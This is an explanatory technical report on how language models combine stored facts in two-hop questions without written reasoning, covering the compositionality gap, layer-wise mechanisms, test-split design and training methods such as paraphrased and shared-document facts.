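# Training language models to combine stored facts without written reasoning

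## What latent fact composition is, and why knowing both facts is not enough

A language model stores facts in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Some questions require two or more of these facts, used in sequence. Latent fact composition means combining stored facts into an answer without writing any intermediate step. Models recall single facts far more reliably than they combine them this way, and a growing body of research aims to improve latent composition through training.

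In this report's invented running example, Marcus Halloway's friend is Delia Crane, and Delia Crane was born in Ashford. Each of these is a single fact, which links a subject to an object through one relation (friend or birthplace). Papers also call this an atomic or one-hop fact. "Where was Marcus Halloway's friend born?" is a two-hop question. The first hop leads from Marcus to Delia and the second from Delia to Ashford. Delia is called the bridge entity because she links the two facts and the question does not name her.

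A model can answer such a question in two ways. It can write out a chain of thought, stating first that Marcus's friend is Delia Crane and then that Delia Crane was born in Ashford. Once the model has written Delia's name, the name becomes part of its input, and the remaining step is no harder than answering a direct question about her. Or the model can write "Ashford" immediately, in which case it has to identify Delia internally. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), by Balesni, Korbak and Evans, compared the two methods on questions about real entities. The leading models of the time scored higher with a chain of thought than without one, though the difference may be shrinking as models get larger.

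### The compositionality gap

Press and colleagues gave the shortfall its name, the compositionality gap, in 2022, when they tested the GPT-3 family on questions about celebrities and encyclopedic facts. In its relative form, the gap counts only the questions for which a model gets both single facts right, and gives the share of those on which it still gets the two-hop answer wrong:

gap = (both single facts right, two-hop answer wrong) ÷ (both single facts right)

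Suppose a model is tested on 100 two-hop questions. It gets both single facts right for 80 of them, and answers 48 of those 80 two-hop questions correctly. It fails the other 32, so the gap is 32 ÷ 80, or 40%. If the model also answers 5 of the remaining 20 correctly, its plain accuracy is 53%, but those 5 do not affect the gap. The model seems to lack at least one of the facts needed for those 5, so it probably guessed or relied on some stored association.

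*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested three models of one to two billion parameters on 20 chains, such as Eiffel Tower to France to Paris. Qwen3-1.7B knew all 40 single facts but answered only 12 of the 20 composed questions correctly, a gap of 40%. After the composed questions were reworded, it answered 14 correctly and the gap fell to 30%. Gemma-3-1B also knew every single fact and answered 11 correctly, a gap of 45%. These figures cannot rank the models, because there were few chains and rewording alone shifted the gap by ten points. A typical error was to give the bridge entity as the answer, such as "Denmark" for the capital of Hamlet's country. The equivalent here would be to answer "Delia Crane" when the question was where.

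Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, measured the gap in models of many sizes. They gave each model ten solved examples of a task and then a new item to answer directly. In the Llama 3 family the gap fell from 72% at 1 billion parameters to 39% at 405 billion, and in the OLMo 2 family from 74% at 1 billion to 49% at 32 billion. The gap shrank less as models grew larger, and it did not shrink at all between the 70-billion model and the instruction-tuned 405-billion model. Only two of the four tasks behind these averages draw on facts about the world (the capital of a park's country and the birth year of a book's author). The other two combine antonyms with translation, and addition with doubling, so the averages describe composition in general and fact recall only in part.

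Scale alone, then, closes the gap slowly. Written reasoning narrows it more but does not close it. With up to 2,000 tokens of reasoning, OpenAI's o4-mini had a gap of 18%, compared with 49% for GPT-4o, a model of the same generation that does not reason before answering. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 had a gap of 31%, compared with 41% for DeepSeek-V3.

The failure can be much starker when researchers control what a model has seen. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) describes an experiment close to the case of Marcus and Delia. The bridge is always one of 100,000 individuals, so a model has to retrieve exactly the right person. For people in a held-out group, models in most of the training set-ups very rarely answered "What is the birthday of X's friend?" correctly, even when they could name X's friend and give that friend's birthday.

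Some of the difficulty of combining facts remains even when a model doesn't have to recall them. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) put all the facts in the prompt: three birth years, three statements that one person was born in the same year as another, and a question that requires following one link and reading off a year. Guessing scores 33.3%, and no model of 8 billion parameters reliably beat that after pretraining on a trillion tokens. Transformers, the standard architecture for language models, reached about 50% when the prompt contained only these seven sentences, but lost most of this advantage when 500 tokens of unrelated text were added. The limit is not universal, since Balesni, Korbak and Evans found that models could combine two newly invented facts directly when both were in the same prompt. But the results show that ordinary pretraining teaches even this basic operation late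 and weakly.

### Two lookups in one forward pass

A transformer turns text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer updates a vector, called the hidden state, at every token position. A layer has two main parts: attention, which brings in information from earlier positions, and a feed-forward network, which transforms the vector at its own position. One run from the bottom layer to the top is called a forward pass, and it yields one new token. Within a pass, information only moves upward, and each layer runs only once.

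To produce "Ashford" in a single pass, a transformer that works through the bridge entity has to do roughly the following:

1. In the lower layers, combine "Marcus Halloway" with "friend" and retrieve Delia Crane, so that the hidden state at that point in the question comes to represent her.
2. Carry this representation, by attention, to the later position where the question mentions birth.
3. In the upper layers, combine the representation of Delia with the birthplace relation and retrieve Ashford.
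4. Convert the result into an output token.

The third step is difficult because Delia's name never appears in the input, so the upper layers have to look up her birthplace from an internal vector. Any facts about Delia stored in the lower layers can't help at this point, because those layers have already run.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, observed this sequence in a small eight-layer transformer trained from scratch on 40,000 single facts about 2,000 invented entities and 200 invented relations. Each two-hop question is three tokens, so the running example would be "Marcus, friend, birthplace", and the correct next token would be "Ashford". They read the hidden states with the logit lens, which applies the model's output step to an intermediate layer to show which token the model would produce if it stopped there. By layer 5, the bridge entity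 had a high probability at the position of the first relation. Above layer 5, the probability of the final answer began to rise at the position of the second relation. The handover between the two hops therefore falls at layer 5 in this model, and would fall elsewhere in a model of a different depth.

Early in training, the model did not yet follow this sequence. The final answer became probable before any clear representation of the bridge had formed. At that stage the model had memorized whole questions with their answers instead of combining facts.

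Large pretrained models also reach right answers without a visible bridge entity. Khandelwal and Pavlick used the logit lens on Llama 3 with 3 billion parameters and could see the antonym of a word appear before its Spanish translation. But when the model correctly gave the birth year of a film's director, they found no trace of the director. In most examples, the bridge was either clearly visible or clearly absent. It was usually absent in tasks where one fixed shift in the model's vector space leads from the question's subject to the answer. The logit lens can miss a representation stored in another format, though a second probing method gave similar results. A correct two-hop answer is therefore weak evidence that a model has taken both hops, because it may have used a shortcut, which is any route to the right answer that bypasses the bridge entity.

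### Why the upper layers lack the second fact

Zhang and colleagues tested which untrained combinations their model could answer. Their training data held all 40,000 single facts, plus composed examples, which are two-hop questions with their answers. They built the composed examples from only 95% of the single facts, called in-distribution (ID) facts. There were 7.2 composed examples for every ID fact, and each combines two facts, so an ID fact appeared in about 14 on average. The model saw the other 5%, called out-of-distribution (OOD) facts, only as single facts. Two letters describe each test question, the first for the type of its first-hop fact and the second for the type of its second-hop fact.

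| Test question | First-hop fact | Second-hop fact | Accuracy after standard training |
|---|---|---|---|
| II | ID | ID | 100% |
| OI | OOD | ID | over 80% |
| IO | ID | OOD | almost zero |
| OO | OOD | OOD | almost zero |

None of these test questions appeared in training. The model fitted its training examples early, but accuracy on II questions rose only long afterwards, a delay known as grokking. Accuracy on OI questions rose later still. Accuracy on IO and OO questions never rose, even after 3.5 million training steps. So the model fails if it has never used "Delia was born in Ashford" as a second hop, even though it answers correctly when asked where Delia was born. Whether it has ever combined "Marcus's friend is Delia" with another fact makes little difference.

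One possible explanation is that the model represents the bridge entity poorly. Zhang and colleagues tested this by entity patching. They took a two-hop question from training and replaced the layer-5 hidden state that represented the bridge with a state from a different single fact ending in the same entity. If the bridge is Delia Crane, the replacement might come from a fact that names her as somebody's sister. If the model still answers "Ashford", the two representations are interchangeable. Putting random noise there instead reduced accuracy, which confirms that the model was using the state. To guard against a leftover trace of the answer, they also took the hidden state of the second relation from a question with a different answer.

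Early in training, the swaps mostly failed. Swaps from ID facts then began to work at about the time accuracy on II questions rose. Swaps from OOD facts began to work later, as accuracy on OI questions rose. The match in timing is a correlation, but the swaps are interventions, and by the end of training they worked for facts the model had only seen alone. So the first hop produces a usable representation of Delia, and the failure must occur after that.

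They attribute the failure to what training on a single fact requires of each part of the network. When the model trains on "Delia, birthplace, Ashford", the token for Delia is in the input. The lower layers look up the answer, and by layer 5 the hidden state already represents Ashford. The upper layers only have to pass it to the output, so they don't learn that Delia was born in Ashford. But in a two-hop question, they receive an internal representation of Delia and need to know her birthplace. The composed training examples teach the upper layers ID facts, but no training does this for OOD facts. To serve as a second hop, a fact must in effect be present in the upper layers as well as the lower ones.

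A linearity test supports this account. Zhang and colleagues took the hidden state at the relation token in an intermediate layer and fitted a linear map (multiplication by one fixed matrix) to predict the state at the same position in the final layer. They then tested the map on examples not used in the fitting. For single facts, the map from layer 5 was almost perfect. The matrix could not have supplied the birthplaces of people it was never fitted on, so the layer-5 state must already have contained the answer. For two-hop questions, the fit was clearly worse at layer 5 and improved over the layers above, as expected if the model was still doing the second lookup in those layers.

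The test does not show whether the upper layers still use the subject when answering a single-fact question, so the researchers blocked attention in three adjacent layers at a time. Blocking attention to the subject in layers 6 to 8 barely affected accuracy on single-fact questions. Blocking attention to the bridge entity in the same layers reduced accuracy on two-hop questions to nearly zero. In the lower layers, blocking attention hurt accuracy on single-fact questions but barely affected two-hop questions.

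These measurements show where each lookup happens, but they do not by themselves prove that the missing upper-layer lookup causes the failures on IO and OO questions. The best evidence that it does is that accuracy on both kinds rose substantially when Zhang and colleagues trained only the upper layers on the OOD facts, presented as internal representations. The main limitation is that the layer-by-layer evidence comes from one small model and a language of three-token facts. A large model has many more layers in which it might happen to store a fact twice.

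### What current models can do with natural facts

Large commercial models now answer many two-hop questions directly when the facts are natural, meaning learned from ordinary training text. In one demanding set of questions, the model must recall a whole number, such as an element's atomic number or a person's age at death, and use it to look up another fact. For example, one question asks who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year equal to 1900 plus the atomic number of rubidium. The model must answer without writing anything first, and always guessing the most common answer scores below 5%.

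On these questions GPT-4 scored 9.7% with two hops and 3.9% with three. With filler, in this case the numbers from 1 to 300 placed after the question, Claude Opus 4 scored 31% and 7%, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 60% and 34%. Filler carries no information but gives the model more token positions at which to compute. Without it, Opus 4 scored 17% and 5%, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 46% and 18%. With four hops, every model was at or near chance. Ignorance of the facts doesn't explain the errors. Claude Opus 4.5, which did worse than Opus 4 at answering directly, got 99.7% of the single-hop questions right, and 96.8% of the full set when it could reason in writing.

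Newer models can combine more facts. In September 2026 Subramani wrote 24 prompts, most of them multi-hop questions, and ran each at least 20 times on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol, with no reasoning tokens. Four of the questions form a sequence in which each new version replaces a name with a description, adding a step. The first asks the model to take the inventor whose name Belgrade's airport bears, count the letters in his surname, and give the element with that atomic number. Astra always answered it correctly, and Sol did so 30% of the time. When "Belgrade" was replaced with the farthest-downstream capital on the Danube, Astra fell to 70% and Sol to zero. Describing the Danube as the longest river through Ulm brought Astra to 62%, and describing Ulm as Einstein's birthplace brought it to 20%. Subramani puts Astra's limit at roughly four or five hops when some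 of the facts are fairly rare, and Sol's at two or three. These tests were informal and used different questions, so the percentages can't be compared directly with the earlier ones for GPT-4 through Gemini 3 Pro, but the improvement from Sol to Astra is large.

The architecture may partly explain this. TechRadar's *GPT-6 Astra lays the foundations for a new way of reasoning* reports that Astra uses "recurrent depth", which lets it go over a problem repeatedly before answering, although Raschka still writes of "architecture rumors". Subramani suggests that such looping gives a model several chances to retrieve facts from its early layers. That would fit Zhang and colleagues' diagnosis well. When they made the top four layers of their small model share parameters with the bottom four, so the same lookup machinery ran twice, accuracy rose from almost zero to 97% on IO questions and 84% on OO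 questions.

Scores on natural facts are of little help in choosing a training method. Astra and Sol may differ in training text, size and architecture, and the scores cannot separate the effects of these differences. Scores also depend on which facts are tested. Opus 4 rose from 31% to 52% when the two-hop questions were restricted to better-known facts. Nobody outside the companies can check which facts the training text had already combined. Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, give the example of the country that hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model could answer correctly because her name and "United States" often appeared together in its training text, or by guessing a frequent host. They excluded questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together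 in training. This removes many shortcuts, but it cannot show what in the training produced the remaining correct answers.

Invented facts avoid this problem. No web page mentions Marcus Halloway, so the experimenter controls how often he appears in the training data, in what words and in which documents, and whether any text connects him with Ashford. The experimenter can then train two copies of a model on data that differ in only one respect, and attribute a difference in their two-hop scores to that change.

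The drawback of this control is that results with invented facts do not always hold for natural ones. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* found that models could combine two separately learned facts without a chain of thought as long as one came from pretraining. A method that fails on two invented facts might therefore do better when one is real.

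## Setting up a test with fact pairs the model has not seen combined

The choice of which invented facts to combine in training limits what a good two-hop score can prove, because a test question can be new to the model in weaker or stronger senses. The table lists six levels of novelty for the question "Where was Marcus's friend born?", assuming that training states both single facts behind it. The levels run from weakest to strongest, according to what the composed training examples contained.

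| Level | What the composed training examples contained |
|---|---|
| New wording | This same question and its answer, phrased differently |
| II | Both facts, each combined with other facts but never with each other |
| OI | Only the birthplace fact, as in "Where was Rosa's neighbor born?", where the neighbor is Delia |
| IO | Only the friendship fact, as in "Where does Marcus's friend work?" |
| OO | Neither fact, though other facts about Marcus and Delia |
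| New entities | No fact about Marcus or Delia |

Success at the first level is not evidence that the model combines facts, because it may have stored "Marcus's friend was born in Ashford" as a single fact and learned to recognize it in other words. From II upward, training never gives the answer to the question, so the model has to reach it some other way. OI and IO each hold out one fact, and neither is logically harder than the other, but IO counts as the stronger test because models usually fail when the second hop is OOD.

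Papers use the label "OOD" for different levels. *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) introduced the set-up that several later studies adapted. Its OOD score covers only OO questions, so readers cannot tell from a score of zero which hop failed. *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (Ye, Yao and colleagues, 2025) separated the four types. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (Venuto and Venuto, 2026) describes an experiment in which Lin and colleagues reported OOD success, but every possible second-hop fact had appeared in the second-hop position during training. The test therefore left out the condition on which models usually fail.

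The label "ID" can also mislead, because a fact may be used in composed examples only as a first hop. For example, "Delia was born in Ashford" is the first hop in "Which county is Delia's birthplace in?" Ye and colleagues removed some facts from the second-hop position in all composed examples. The model then failed test questions that needed those facts as second hops. It failed even when they still appeared as first hops, so a question can count as II but give the same result as an IO question.

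How often this happens by accident depends on the composed-to-single ratio φ, here the number of composed examples per ID fact. If the experimenter draws composed examples at random, about e^(−φ) of the II test questions will have a second-hop fact that was never used as a second hop in training. That is less than 0.1% of questions at a ratio of 7.2, but 37% at a ratio of 1, where a low II score may reflect these gaps in the training data more than any inability to combine facts.

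The strongest level needs a different design, since a random split of facts leaves almost every entity with some ID facts. In *DiscoLoop*, Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026) built two graphs of 500 entities each, which use the same 50 relations but share no entities. Each entity has 10 facts, so each graph holds 5,000 single facts and 50,000 two-hop questions. Training included the single facts of both graphs, plus 10,000 composed examples from the first graph only. The test used 2,000 unseen questions from each graph. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* uses the same design with two groups of people, where each person's friends all belong to that person's group.

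This is harder than OO because the model never practices starting a lookup from its internal representation of a new entity. If only Delia's birthplace is OOD, the model can still learn to start a lookup from Delia, because composed examples ask where Marcus's friend works or studied. Fu and colleagues trained a looped transformer, which runs the same layers twice, and it scored 71.1% on the first graph and 8.3% on the second. Zhang and colleagues' looped model reached 84% on OO questions. The two studies also differ in graph size and in the number of composed examples per fact (2 against 7.2), so the split may explain only part of the difference. The new-entity level matters most to anyone who wants to teach a model about new people or products without writing composed examples for each one.

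### The numbers behind a 95/5 split

Wang et al., Ye et al. and Zhang et al. all used a graph of 2,000 entities with 20 facts each, which gives 40,000 single facts, split into 38,000 ID facts and 2,000 OOD facts. Every fact ends in an entity that has 20 facts of its own, so it can be the first hop of 20 two-hop questions. That makes 800,000 questions, which divide as follows.

| Type | Share of all two-hop questions | Expected number |
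|---|---|---|
| II | 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% | 722,000 |
| OI | 0.05 × 0.95 = 4.75% | 38,000 |
| IO | 0.95 × 0.05 = 4.75% | 38,000 |
| OO | 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% | 2,000 |

A model that answers every II and OI question correctly but fails every question with an OOD second hop would score 95% on a random sample of all two-hop questions.

Even without the questions used in training, a pooled score mostly measures the mix of question types, so each type needs its own score. At 7.2 composed examples per ID fact, training uses 273,600 II questions and leaves 448,400. On a random sample of the untrained questions, the same model scores 92.4%. Wang and colleagues also tried a ratio of 18, which uses 684,000 II questions. IO questions then make up a much larger share of the sample, and the score drops to 65.5%, although the model can do exactly the same things in all three cases.

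Ye and colleagues therefore drew equal samples of 3,000 questions per type. Zhang and colleagues did the same except for OO, where they had 1,987 questions, probably all that their graph contained. Smaller graphs yield even fewer OO questions. Venuto and Venuto's main experiments use 200 entities with 20 facts each, which should yield only about 200, so one answer changes the score by half a percentage point.

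With three hops, a 5% OOD share would leave 0.0125% of questions with all three facts OOD. Ye and colleagues raised the OOD share to 20% for their three-hop tests, which makes 0.8% of questions fully OOD. But the share also affects the result. They argue that models succeed on OI questions only because ID facts are the large majority and bring the representations of OOD facts into alignment with their own. Two studies with different OOD shares may therefore get different results on OI questions even if they use the same training method.

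### Checks to run on the results

A two-hop failure is weak evidence that a model can't combine facts if it never learned the single facts. An average over all facts can hide this problem, so a test should report single-fact recall separately for each group of facts. In one set-up of *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, the model recalled 96% of single facts about people in the group with composed examples, but only 40% about people in the held-out group. If recall errors were independent, the model would know both facts for only 16% of the held-out questions.

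The wording of the recall test matters too, because a model can pass by rote if the questions are the same ones it saw in training. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* tested recall with such questions, but it also asked the two-hop questions with a chain of thought. The models mostly answered those correctly, so they could use both facts in a new context and failed only to combine them without written reasoning.

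The next figure to compute is accuracy on questions where the model recalls both facts, which equals one minus the compositionality gap. This figure can mislead when two training methods teach a model different facts. Suppose method A teaches both facts for 1,000 questions and the model answers 300 correctly, or 30%. Method B teaches both facts for only the 400 easiest questions and the model answers 160 correctly, or 40%. B looks better, though the model trained with A may well have answered more of those same 400 correctly. Yang and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing models only on questions where every model recalls both facts.

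Accuracy can also miss partial learning, which the loss can reveal. The loss on an answer is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives it. It can fall during training even if the model isn't combining facts, for example because the model learns that the answers are always towns. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* therefore compares the loss on the correct answers with the loss on the same answers shuffled among the questions. Learning that answers are towns lowers both equally, so the losses differ only if the model links particular questions to their answers. For pairs of invented facts learned in separate documents, the two losses stayed nearly identical throughout training in both Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B.

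For open-weight models, the same study restricted output to tokens from valid answers, so the success rate of guessing is known. It also rejected any response that named the bridge entity.

Shuffled answers are too easy a comparison when one training document contains several chains. For example, a document might name Marcus and three other people, then all their friends, then all the friends' birthplaces. A model could learn only that Marcus goes with the four towns in that document. It would then give Ashford, the correct answer, a higher probability than a town drawn from the whole test set, without having learned which of the four is right. Comparing Ashford with the other three towns avoids this problem. If the model does not give Ashford a higher probability than those, it has learned only which names appear together.

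*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* reports an experiment that put facts about 10 other chains into the same document as the target chain. Accuracy fell to chance, but the loss stayed lower on the correct answers than on shuffled ones, and the paper suggests that the model still learned some two-hop reasoning. However, the shuffled answers came from the whole test set, so the model could produce the same gap just by associating names that appear in the same document.

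Finally, the composed statement may appear in the training data. Symbolic data are generated so that they exclude it, but if a language model wrote the training documents, one of them may mention "Marcus and his Ashford-born friend". A search for documents that contain both names in any form will find such cases. The experimenter should also check whether the model can get the right answer without combining the facts. If Marcus was born in Ashford too, a model that ignores the word "friend" and gives his own birthplace will be marked correct. Shared birthplaces will be common if the data contain few towns.

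### Natural facts and the SOCRATES dataset

Researchers who didn't train a model can rarely search its training text to check whether two real-world facts appear together. Yang and colleagues built the SOCRATES dataset to make such overlap as unlikely as they could. They started with pairs of facts from Wikidata, a public database, and chose relations whose individual facts are well known but that people seldom write down together. One question asks for the national anthem of the country where the Royal University of Law and Economics is located. The bridge is Cambodia and the answer is "Nokor Reach".

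They then removed questions that a model could easily answer without recalling the bridge. For example, they removed a question about which country hosted an event in a person's birth year if the person was born in that country. They also removed questions where the subject's name gives away the bridge, as "University of Washington" does for the United States. To find these, they asked two other language models to guess the country from the name alone.

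The main filter took about 100,000 questions and dropped every one whose subject and answer appear in the same document, under any of their known names. Because the models' training data is secret, Yang and colleagues instead searched six public training corpora with about 4.8 billion different documents. The filter left about 32,000 questions. They then reduced the number of questions with a year as the bridge, the most common kind, and kept 7,232 questions.

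A further filter works separately for each model. Turid Balke was born in 1921, and the physics laureate for that year is Albert Einstein. But a model may also give Einstein's name when the prompt leaves out Balke and reads only "In the year, the Nobel Prize in Physics was awarded to". If a model gets both the full question and this shortened version right, the question no longer counts for that model. The filter can only remove correct answers, including some that the model may have reached through the bridge, so it lowers the score and makes the remaining successes more convincing.

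To measure the effect of these safeguards, Yang and colleagues made a second dataset without them, with nearly the same mix of question types. Averaged over models, accuracy on questions where the model knew both facts was about a third as high on SOCRATES as on the second dataset. Because the second dataset left out every safeguard at once, the comparison does not show how much of the difference is due to the document search. Yang and colleagues also searched one public corpus for the celebrity questions that Press and colleagues had used to measure the compositionality gap. For 85% of those questions, the subject and answer appeared together in at least one document.

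The filters also make the overall SOCRATES score almost entirely a measure of questions with a year as the bridge, because these pass the document search far more often and make up 96% of the dataset. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 8.4% overall and GPT-4o 7.6%, the best results among the 41 models tested in 2024. They scored 6.7% and 5.7% on questions with year bridges, compared with 82.6% and 84.5% on those with country bridges. The country scores come from at most 166 questions.

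Missed documents probably do not explain the success with countries. When Yang and colleagues also dropped the country questions whose subject and answer appeared together in Google Search results, accuracy fell by only 3% in relative terms, averaged over the five models that still had enough questions. For one small model, OLMo 7B, they could search all of the actual training data. The model learned both facts for 110 questions whose subject and answer never appeared together in that data, and it answered 13 of these questions correctly at some point in training. For 12 of the 13, it did so only after it had learned both facts.

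SOCRATES is designed to guarantee only that the composed fact is new. Training text may well have used Cambodia's anthem as a second hop in sentences about other subjects, which would put the question at level II or OI of the six, and nobody has checked. Yang and colleagues suggest that models do well with countries because training text often combines facts about them, though they call this untested. If they are right, the high scores for countries are weak evidence of how well models combine facts they have only seen alone.

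## Stating the single facts: paraphrases and shared documents

The simplest methods change only how the training text states the single facts. A trainer can restate "Delia Crane was born in Ashford" in many wordings, or put it in the same document as "Marcus Halloway's friend is Delia Crane". Restating a fact makes it retrievable but has not been enough to produce direct two-hop answers. Putting both facts in one document does produce some, though possibly because the model links Marcus to Ashford without going through Delia.

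### Varied wording makes a fact retrievable

A model can reproduce a sentence from its training text and still be unable to use the fact in it. Allen-Zhu and Li showed this in Part 3.1 of *Physics of Language Models* (2023). They invented 100,000 people and gave each a six-sentence biography with a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and city of work. They trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on the biographies and fine-tuned them on questions about half of the people. Then they asked the same kinds of questions about the other half, who appeared in the biographies but not in the fine-tuning questions.

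The results depended almost entirely on how the biographies varied.

| Biographies of each person in training | Accuracy on people without training questions |
|---|---|
| One, in a fixed sentence order | 9.7% |
| One, with its sentences shuffled once | 4.4% |
| The same six sentences in five shuffled orders | 70% |
| Five different wordings in a fixed order | 41% |
| Five different wordings, each shuffled | 96.6% |

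The model in the first row had memorized the biographies. When processing a biography, it predicted the first token of each attribute with over 99% accuracy. Neither a model five times larger nor 1,350 passes over the data fixed the problem.

To locate the facts, Allen-Zhu and Li trained a simple classifier to read each attribute from the model's last hidden state at different points in a biography. When the model had been trained on one biography per person, the classifier could identify the employer only about 2% of the time until the word just before the employer's name, where accuracy rose to nearly 100%. The model had linked the employer to the preceding text (this birth date, this university, this major) instead of to the person. The birth date, which always came directly after the name, was a partial exception, and the model answered 33% of questions about it correctly. With five reworded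 and shuffled biographies per person, the classifier could read all six attributes almost perfectly as soon as the name had appeared.

This matters for composition because the second hop has to start from Delia alone. If the model has learned to recall Ashford from a series of earlier sentences about her, an internal representation of Delia is unlikely to retrieve it.

Allen-Zhu and Li recommend rewriting the training text with a small language model, which takes little compute and doesn't need to know the facts itself, and prompting it to reorder sentences as well as reword them. The rewritten text has to be part of the training that first teaches the facts, since later fine-tuning on questions did not enable the model to answer questions about facts it had memorized in only one form. Rewriting only some people's biographies still helps the rest: when some people had varied biographies,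 accuracy also rose for people with only one. An alternative is to mix questions about half of the people into the training text from the start, which gave 86.6% accuracy on the other half even with a single biography each. If a model completes the training sentence correctly but fails when a question supplies only the name, its training text needs more variation.

*Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers* (2025) proves a related result for a one-layer transformer. Fine-tuning has to cover enough of the relation wordings through which the model learned the facts in pretraining, but it doesn't have to revisit every fact. Suppose pretraining states each fact K times, fine-tuning uses N examples, and there are R possible relation wordings. If N × K grows no faster than R, stored facts can remain inaccessible. With enough coverage, the error becomes exponentially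 small.

### Thirty paraphrases and no direct answers

A model that can retrieve each fact from a name still may not be able to answer a two-hop question directly. The main experiment in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* tested this with 693 invented chains of facts, such as "Russ is married to Hay" followed by "Hay was born in Showing". The names are ordinary short words, chosen so that each is one token. Balesni, Korbak and Evans split the chains into two groups.

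| Chains | Single-fact questions | Two-hop questions with written reasoning | Two-hop questions with direct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 450 demonstrated | Training | Training | Training |
| 243 held out | Training | Test | Test |

Templates produced 30 wordings of every training question. Each demonstrated chain supplied four questions and each held-out chain supplied two, for a total of 68,580 question-and-answer pairs. Each pair was a separate document, so the two facts of a held-out chain never appeared together. The demonstrated chains were meant to teach the models a general method for answering two-hop questions, which they could then apply to the held-out facts.

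Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o all recalled the single facts almost perfectly. They also did well on the held-out two-hop questions when they reasoned in writing, although GPT-4o did worse than the smaller GPT-4o-mini. Without written reasoning, all four performed at chance, and the loss of the two open-weight models showed no sign of partial learning.

Balesni, Korbak and Evans changed Llama 3's training mixture, removing the examples with written reasoning in one run and all two-hop examples in another. Accuracy on two-hop questions answered without written reasoning stayed at chance in both runs. Two-hop accuracy with written reasoning fell considerably, while single-fact recall held up. Training on paraphrased single facts alone was therefore not enough for the model to reason well about them in writing. It also needed examples of the format.

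Paraphrases give the model the knowledge that written reasoning uses. They do not train it to start a lookup from an internal representation of Hay, because every rewording of "Hay was born in Showing" names her in the input. Under Zhang and colleagues' explanation, the lower layers can handle all 30 versions, so the upper layers still lack the fact.

Balesni, Korbak and Evans suggest a somewhat different cause. When a model learns that Russ's spouse is Hay, it learns to represent Hay in a form suited to outputting her name. When it learns where Hay was born, it learns to use her name as input. They speculate that the output form may not work as the start of another lookup. Zhang and colleagues swapped hidden states in a small model and found that representations produced by the first hop worked well in the second, which is evidence against this explanation for that model. But that model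 had trained on far more composed examples, and nobody has done the same test on the models in this experiment.

*Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* compares how much information models must store to answer two-hop questions directly and with written reasoning. Its results also fit the hypothesis that a model has to learn every fact twice to answer directly, but only once to answer with written reasoning. Another paraphrase would only restate the fact in the same role, so there is little reason to expect it to help when 30 did not.

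However, the experiment is a severe test. Each bridge entity takes part in exactly two single facts and one two-hop fact, so no demonstrated question involves Russ or Hay. This is the strongest of the six levels of novelty, new entities. The demonstrated chains also include only 450 distinct composed facts for 900 single facts, a composed-to-single ratio of 0.5, compared with 7.2 in the study by Zhang and colleagues. Writing each composed question in 30 ways does not raise the ratio, because all 30 combine the same two facts. The failure shows that paraphrase does not make up for this shortage of composed examples, but a larger and more varied set might still succeed.

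### Putting both facts in one document

Balesni, Korbak and Evans then put both facts in the same training document and kept the rest of the set-up. For example, one document asked the model about Russ, and the answer was "Russ is married to Hay. Hay was born in Showing." They did this for both the held-out and the demonstrated chains. Llama 3 8B had given no correct direct answers when the facts were in separate documents, but its average accuracy on direct answers over three training runs was now above zero.

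In real text, other material often separates two related facts, so they also tried putting distractor text between the facts. When the extra sentences described Russ and Hay, giving their heights and mentioning that they go climbing together, accuracy stayed about the same. When the extra sentences came from other chains, accuracy fell but remained above chance with three extra chains, and fell to chance with ten.

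The order of the two facts should matter because a language model learns to predict each token from the tokens before it. In "Marcus's friend is Delia. Delia was born in Ashford", the model predicts "Ashford" after reading about Marcus, so training can strengthen a link from Marcus to Ashford. Reversing the sentences puts "Ashford" before any mention of Marcus, so training doesn't strengthen that link. Models that learn a fact in one direction generally don't learn it in the other, a failure called the reversal curse. For example, a model trained on "Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman to travel to space" may be unable to name the first woman to travel to space. Balesni, Korbak and Evans therefore always put the friend or spouse fact first. They did not measure how much accuracy would drop in the reverse order.

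They explain the gain the same way. "Russ" predicts only "Hay" when the facts are in separate documents, but it also predicts "Showing" when they share a document, so the model can learn that connection directly.

### Association or composition

If that explanation is right, the direct answers may involve no composition. A two-hop question about Marcus asks for a town, and his training document mentions only one. A model that has learned "Marcus goes with Ashford" will answer correctly even if it has never identified his friend. The model could therefore store the composed fact as a single fact, even though the document never states it.

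The distractor results fit this interpretation. Sentences about height and climbing add no towns, so a model can still answer correctly by associating Marcus with the only town in his document. With three extra chains, a model that has learned only which names and towns share a document would be right at most a quarter of the time, and with ten, at most about 9% of the time. The results don't rule out composition, because extra chains also put more distance between the two facts and make the document harder to learn from, which could lower the accuracy of a model that does combine them.

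Other evidence also shows that models readily form such associations. In a variant of the biographies by Allen-Zhu and Li, the birth date and birth city always appeared as a pair, with the date first, while the pairs appeared in random order and varied wording. The classifier predicted the city much more accurately once the text had given the date, even though the researchers had chosen dates and cities independently. The model had linked the city to the date that regularly preceded it. Shuffling sentences breaks such links, which is why it makes facts retrievable from a name. A shared document with a fixed order may succeed because it creates a link between the facts it contains.

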